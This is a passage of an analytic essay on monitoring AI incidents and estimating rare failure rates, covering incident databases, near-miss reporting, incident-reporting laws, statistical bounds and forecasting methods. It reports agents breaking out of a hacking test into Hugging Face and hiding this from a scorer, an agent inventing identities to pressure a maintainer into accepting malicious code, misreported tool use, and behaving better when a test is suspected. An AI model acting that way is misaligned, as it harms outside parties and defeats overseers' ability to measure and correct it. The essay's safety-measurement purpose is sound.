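If the use of a system doubles, the harm per use halves, and journalists report a 50% larger share of the harms, the number of recorded harms rises by half (2 × 0.5 × 1.5), even though each use has become safer. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose estimating use and harm separately, and not classifying a trend when the evidence is too weak. They start with a precise question of the form "among these subjects in this situation, how many suffered this harm in this period?"

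They tried this on conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage it. A language model found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 were six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. One entry can represent many cases, so the estimated harm count for 2025 was much higher than the number of entries, between 10,014 and 110,025.

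The recorded rise is therefore either sixfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on the unit. Neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became. A company's decision to release a number may account for much of the difference.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) reports that news coverage also favours novel and emotional stories with clear harm, and that databases can take months to include them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, probably undercounts harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, because they rarely produce a single event to report. It also assigns only one main failure mode to each incident, so it has the same limits as the agent taxonomies that label only the decisive error.

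Reporting habits also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity makes journalists ignore routine failures. It predicts that under-reporting will be the larger effect. If so, failures could be rising even if the number of reports in a database stays flat.

These databases can still show that a predicted failure is possible, which takes only one well-documented case, and they can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Without a denominator, such as the total number of times the systems were used, they can't show how often these failures happen.

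### Guessing causes from news stories

In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". A journalist could report the mistranslation and the arrest, but not why the software made the error.

Pittaras and McGregor (2023) tried to fill this gap for the AIID in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. Their scheme labels each incident with the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical fault that caused the failure. The annotator starts with the purpose, which news stories nearly always give, then uses expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same purpose to infer the likely technology, and finally infers the likely faults. In the Facebook case, the purpose was translation, and the suggested faults were biased data and too little training data.

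Specialists applied the scheme to 41 incidents, 12.4% of the database at the time. They marked each label "known" or "potential", and 51% were "potential". They gave each incident an average of 1.2 labels for its purpose, 2.4 for its technology and 3.8 for its faults, about which the news stories offered the least evidence.

Using earlier incidents as a guide is practical but can spread errors. If annotators wrongly blame one translation failure on too little training data, that label becomes a reason to label the next failure the same way. After ten such cases, the database would appear to contain a pattern. Pittaras and McGregor keep the text behind each label and the annotator's reasons, which would help someone trace the mistake, but they don't report how often annotators agree. They also plan to show new annotators the labels others have assigned, which would make any later measure of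 agreement, such as kappa, hard to interpret.

The Hugging Face breach shows that an informed guess can be very wrong. In July, an annotator with access to every news story would probably have recorded the breach as an attempt to steal answers.

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) instead rates agent incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intended limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. This avoids having to name a technical fault. But judging whether the agent acted knowingly still requires evidence about what it had taken into account, and few news stories include an agent's reasoning.

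### Why near misses count

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misread its clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same error and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to collect such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can send reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The FAA, which regulates aviation, does not use the reports as evidence against the people who filed them. It also waives fines and licence suspensions for many unintentional violations if the person reported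 within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

Near misses are worth collecting because they are much more common than accidents and the people involved survive to explain them. OpenAI had several before the Hugging Face breach. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of the shared software service. OpenAI shut down that copy of the service and resumed hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is mainly about these missed signals.

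An outside body that had received the May and June reports might have recognised that the problems OpenAI's staff saw as separate were the same. It could also have asked other companies to look for message boards in their own tests. But a scheme like ASRS depends on somebody noticing a problem. The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dates from April, and the company found it only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face disclosure. A scheme for AI agents would have to combine confidential reports with routine log searches.

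ASRS reports are also voluntary, so they can't provide error rates, and an AI version would share this limit. Harris and colleagues found that SHERPA couldn't be validated against such reports because they contain too little detail about how pilots used their controls. Reports in an AI scheme could be more detailed if each came with the trace.

### What the law requires

Four legal duties cover AI incidents in the European Union, California and New York.

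| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom and when | Published? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | National authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No duty to publish | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
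| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, "without undue delay" | No duty to publish | August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm; theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; certain deception of the developer | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Individual reports stay confidential; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
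| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Serious safety incidents of similar kinds | A state office, within 72 hours | No duty to publish the reports | January 1, 2027 |

High-risk systems are those the EU considers especially likely to affect safety or rights, such as AI used in hiring or in medical devices. Most of the duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, and the duties will now start on December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably produce few reports before those dates.

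Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The intrusion at Hugging Face seems to fit that category, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol. The unreleased research model is a harder case, because OpenAI had not placed it on the market.

Whether California's law requires a report of the breach depends on its definitions, and lawyers could argue either side. The breach killed and injured nobody, so the most likely ground for a mandatory report is deception. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception, which favours reporting. But METR found that the agents' concealment was aimed at an automated scorer rather than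 at people, and whether catastrophic risk increased is a matter of judgement. The near misses of May and June would be even less likely to qualify.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. They also note that the EU's two reporting channels lead to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or share what they receive. These laws may help officials respond to individual disasters, but they will be much less useful to researchers who want to check predictions, because the four duties mostly cover events that are already serious and none requires developers to report uneventful runs.

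### Evaluators inside the companies

A more promising source of data appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

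Databases and legal reports omit the runs in which nothing went wrong, but someone who works inside a company all year could see them. That person could also define an error before looking for it, count the opportunities for it, have two people classify the results separately, and record near misses while the logs still exist. When OpenAI replaced the compromised software service on July 6, it erased the messages on the service's board, though it kept a copy of the old storage.

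Whether embedded evaluators can do this depends on their terms. METR's investigators could not choose their dates or search the company's systems. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge in a footnote that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced their judgement calls in drafting and editing. An evaluator who shares an office with the company for years, and depends on its goodwill for access, may feel that pressure more strongly. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which has the legal power to investigate American air accidents without an airline's invitation.

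Companies have good reason to resist sharing detailed records, which could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI withheld the number of agents it had launched on those grounds. Publishing the exact share that joined the attack would also have revealed the total to anyone who knew that about 700 had joined. But OpenAI could publish a range, such as 1% to 5%, or give the figure to an auditor in confidence, and either would be more useful than no denominator.

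Security is a stronger objection, since a full account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. Software companies usually handle this by delaying publication until the flaw has been fixed. OpenAI told the maker of the shared software about one flaw on July 6, seven weeks before it published its report. An error record can also leave out the method of attack, as long as it includes the limit the agent crossed, the task it had, and how many other agents had the same opportunity.

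Reports can also become evidence in court. After the breach, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records. Aviation reporting rules protect people who report promptly, but not those involved in crimes or accidents. This approach transfers only partly to AI companies, because a pilot may die from the next error if nobody fixes the problem, whereas an AI company's error can harm someone else, as happened to Hugging Face. Protecting near-miss reports from penalties would be easier to justify than protecting a company from claims by those it harmed.

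The incentive to under-report may be the hardest to remove. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) lists organisations' reluctance and the lack of incentives among the main barriers. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more failures than one that doesn't, and so will look worse. Fines for failing to report help only if someone else can discover the failure. Victims sometimes can. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the intrusion three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. Companies could also publish how many runs they searched along with how many incidents they found. Readers could then distinguish a company that found six incidents in 141,006 runs from one that found none because it checked only a hundred.

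## What records of present systems can say about later ones

Suppose an evaluator inside an AI company watches 300 runs of an agent and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the evaluator can calculate how far above. If the agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

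(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator sees no failures in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A company that starts a million such runs a day could have 10,000 failures a day, and that would still be consistent with the evaluator's result.

Lowering the bound to one in a million requires three million clean runs. At ten minutes per run, that would take one machine 57 years, or a thousand machines about three weeks. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the evaluator notices only half of the failures and counts the rest as clean runs, the bound after a clean record is 6/n.

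### Why testing alone falls short

Aviation engineers face a harder version of this problem because they want catastrophic failures of flight control software to occur less than once in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can establish such a rate by testing. By the 3/n rule, testing would have to run for three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the software.

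They also rejected the shortcut of testing two separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming that takes about as many tests as testing the pair directly. For example, if each program fails once in 1,000 runs and both must fail before anything bad happens, multiplying gives a failure rate of one in a million after only a few thousand test runs of each program. The shortcut looks even worse when one language model checks another, since models share many of their errors.

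In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is only about even. To be confident about a much longer period, the assessor needs some reason beyond that record.

For conventional software, that reason is usually a detailed understanding of the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider this infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a system's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. They recommend trusting the AI component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can verify.

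AI companies have one advantage over aircraft makers. A popular chatbot handles millions of conversations in a short time, so three million runs are feasible. But most of those runs happen after release, and the company may replace the model before anyone finishes examining them.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a count of incidents along with the total number of runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026 with seven different models, and in ten of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

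Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5% to 14.4% by the Wilson method. But this combined rate doesn't describe any single model. AISI attributes two of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
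|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often and found the same rates, the pooled share would have been 11.5%.

The intervals are also too narrow because they assume independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by Mythos 5.

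The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents in other runs broke the rules even when the task was solvable. These 122 runs are also the ones in which AISI's security staff noticed something wrong. If AISI audited 1,000 earlier runs and found nothing, the share would fall to 0.9%.

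Anthropic's search of its own evaluations found six intrusions in 141,006 runs. The share AISI found is nearly 2,000 times as high, partly because the two organisations counted different things in different conditions. An ordinary customer's risk could be lower than either figure, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. AISI's report is good evidence that such behaviour is possible and some evidence that Mythos 5 was more prone to it than the other models in its test.

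### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

A record with no failures is more informative if the evaluator also knows how close each run came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query it refuses once may produce a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for each query in a small test set, then estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

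The estimate comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The method assumes that −ln p, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query, shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 gives a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the riskiest in 1,000 does so 0.1% of the time. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75, and applying the same factor again gives the forecasts.

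| Number of queries | −ln p | Riskiest query's chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% (forecast) |

In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set instead of using two points.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries written by a language model as the test set and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers.

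The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some of the misses were therefore very large, although they mostly involved tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model.

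Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to two-choice questions when given different instructions about its role. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test set had made the model favour the bad answer. The simpler method was off by 18 points on those questions. Developers most need forecasts in these cases, but the method's advantage was smaller there.

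Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with measurements, which few studies of future AI failures do. But their simulated deployments consisted of more queries from the same source, put to the same model, and were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test sets. They did not test whether the forecasts hold when users change what they ask. They also had to choose in advance which behaviour to measure, so the method can forecast how often a known failure will occur but can't reveal an unknown one.

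### Rare kinds of query

The extrapolation can fail badly if the deployment contains a kind of query that the test set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a kind of prompt that occurs once in 100 million queries. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The highest scores in the test set would come only from ordinary prompts.

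They tried the method on real user prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, measuring the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum conclude that a better forecasting formula wouldn't always help, because a model's scores on common prompts may be a poor guide to its scores on rare ones. They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In their two main experiments, a password game and a simulated maze with traps, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 60 and 14. The improvement on toxic prompts was smaller, typically a factor of about three. Even the trained models are predictable only for the kinds of failure the researchers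 chose to score.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise the earlier work for relying on hand-made stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of one specific sentence. To estimate the probability of any harmful answer, they sampled five models' answers to 313 harmful requests and had another model judge them.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
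|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer after 10,000 attempts, even for a perfectly safe model. The large differences between models suggest that these mistakes don't explain all of the increase, but a search for rare failures needs a judge that wrongly flags safe answers less often than the failures occur.

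Angell and colleagues avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time by altering the model to give harmful answers more often, then correcting for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500, and each is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the 50 together count as 0.05. The estimated rate for the original model is therefore 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this method.

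They also found that innocent changes in wording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. A test record based on one wording of each request may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people phrase it differently.

### Will later failures be consistent?

A log of past failures is more useful for prediction if the system fails in the same way each time. Suppose two coding agents each fail an average of 20 tests out of 100. The first fails the same 20 every time, while the second has a 20% chance of failing any given test. An analyst can use the first agent's log to predict which tests it will fail tomorrow, but can use the second's only to estimate how many.

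Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. For pass-or-fail tests like these, it is 0 for the first agent and 0.8 for the second.

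Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning also had a larger share of error from variance. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but an agent can't average actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a folder.

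The results for model size were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about equally consistent or less consistent, though this trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that their measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion. A system with tiny errors, nearly all due to variance, would count as highly incoherent but might still be very good at achieving its goals. RobertM also argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

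Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a system whose errors are mostly variance would at least be unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal in every copy. On model size, he pointed out that errors became less consistent in two of the three settings the paper summarised. But one of these was a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, organisations and AI models, and the other used small models trained to imitate a mathematical procedure. Results were mixed in the third setting, which used ordinary language models. Another reply from the paper's side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead.

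The measure is also awkward to use on pass-or-fail tests. An agent that always fails scores 0, but a better agent that passes 30% of the time scores 0.3. A rising score on hard tasks can therefore simply mean that a model has begun to solve them.

The finding about longer reasoning is stronger, though its cause is disputed. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to a wider range of answers than a short one, whatever model produces it. The variation would then come from the questions, which weakens the hot mess paper's claims about models but matters less to someone who only wants to know what failures on long tasks will look like.

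In the Hugging Face breach a few months later, about 700 agents worked for days towards the same end, fooling a scorer. Hägele and colleagues had said that badly specified training goals could still produce consistent failures, and that research on gaming the score would become relatively more important. Since their account allows for both random and consistent failures, the breach neither confirms nor refutes it. The agents also read one another's messages, whereas the experiments measured variance across separate attempts, so we can infer little from that variance about what happens when copies of a model can coordinate.

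### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Companies can check a forecast for a new model soon after they release it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. They then counted how often the new responses showed each kind of misbehaviour.

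OpenAI researchers registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking before they could look at real usage data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The whole study covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (The Daily Pac, 2026) reports that the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the estimate would be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were roughly tenfold.

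OpenAI says that its simulation predicted changes in the rates better than a forecast based on the previous deployment did, as quoted in PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI model behavior*. Both forecasts used old records, but the simulation took only the situations from them and had the new model supply the behaviour. A company that wants its logs to remain useful should therefore keep the users' requests and the context the model was given, as well as a count of what went wrong.

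The study also found a failure that a list of past errors would probably have missed. GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behavior the study called "calculator hacking". According to The Daily Pac, automated checks of the simulated responses would have caught it before release.

The method works best for common failures in conversation. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that the method loses precision as failures become rare, and OpenAI says that rare or severe risks still need other tests. The method is hardest to apply to agents that use tools, because researchers may have to rebuild the files and websites the original agent could see. The old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a better model exists.

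Outsiders usually can't repeat the study because they don't have the private conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest public collections such as WildChat as a starting point, though not as a substitute for representative traffic.

### Longer tasks and suspected tests

Records of short tasks become less useful when companies give agents longer ones, even if the model stays the same. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step. If the steps are independent and it can't undo its errors, it will make at least one in 9.5% of 100-step tasks and 63% of 1,000-step tasks. Records of short tasks can't show whether the agent would do better than this on long tasks by checking its work, or worse at the later steps by building on its mistakes.

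AISI's incident shows how an old record can mislead people about a newer model. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Years of failure-free runs with those models would not have corrected the mistake, because the 3/n rule limits the estimated failure rate only for the system that produced the runs.

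A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues say that models can generally recognise pre-release evaluations as tests. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from those of real use, and the human comparison group scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does.

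A clean record could be very misleading if a system behaved better when it suspected a test. For example, an agent might break a rule in 1% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of the evaluator's runs, it will break the rule in only 0.1% of them. The evaluator would then have a 74% chance of seeing no violations in 300 runs, although the rate in real use could be ten times as high as in the test. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the rate in testing but would not reveal the rate in real use.

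An agent might also behave worse in a test than it would with real people, if it believes its targets are fictional. AISI can't yet say to what extent its agents believed this, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. OpenAI regards evidence from real usage as less vulnerable to this problem, which is another reason to replay real conversations.

### Predicting new failures from old ones

In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected reported failures of AI systems and argued from them that failures would become more frequent and more serious. He also generalized from his examples that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.

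The rule is hard to refute because it sets no deadline, and a system that hasn't failed yet may still do so. It also misses much of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. "Failed to do its task" describes this poorly, because the agents hacked very well.

The forecast that failures will become more frequent is easier to check in principle. Databases contain more incidents than they did in 2019, but the counts also rise with use and press coverage, so they can't show whether AI now fails more often per use. The forecast that failures will become more serious looks more plausible after the breaches of 2026, although a few striking cases don't establish a trend.

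Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why past failures are a weaker guide for AI than for most machines. Engineers can estimate a power grid's failure rate from the known failure rates of its generators and transformers. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, its developers keep changing it, and it may fail in ways that its designers did not foresee. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating likelihood only in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each estimate.

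New abilities seem to bring new failures. A chatbot without internet access can't create false identities to deceive a software maintainer, and AISI says it had never before seen an agent use such social engineering against real people. But parts of these failures are familiar, since people gamed performance targets and lied to get past reviewers long before AI agents did. An analyst could reasonably have predicted deception from that history, but only by also knowing that the agent could open accounts and send messages.

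Researchers could measure how much records of past AI failures help analysts predict new ones. They could give two groups of analysts the same description of an unreleased agent, including its tools, permissions and tasks, and give only one group the records. Each group would list the errors it expected, and after release the researchers would count hits, misses and false alarms, as Harris and colleagues did with SHERPA. If the group with the records did no better than the other, its predictions would have come more from the description than from past failures. The researchers would have to use a future model, because analysts who have read about the breaches of 2026 can no longer predict them.
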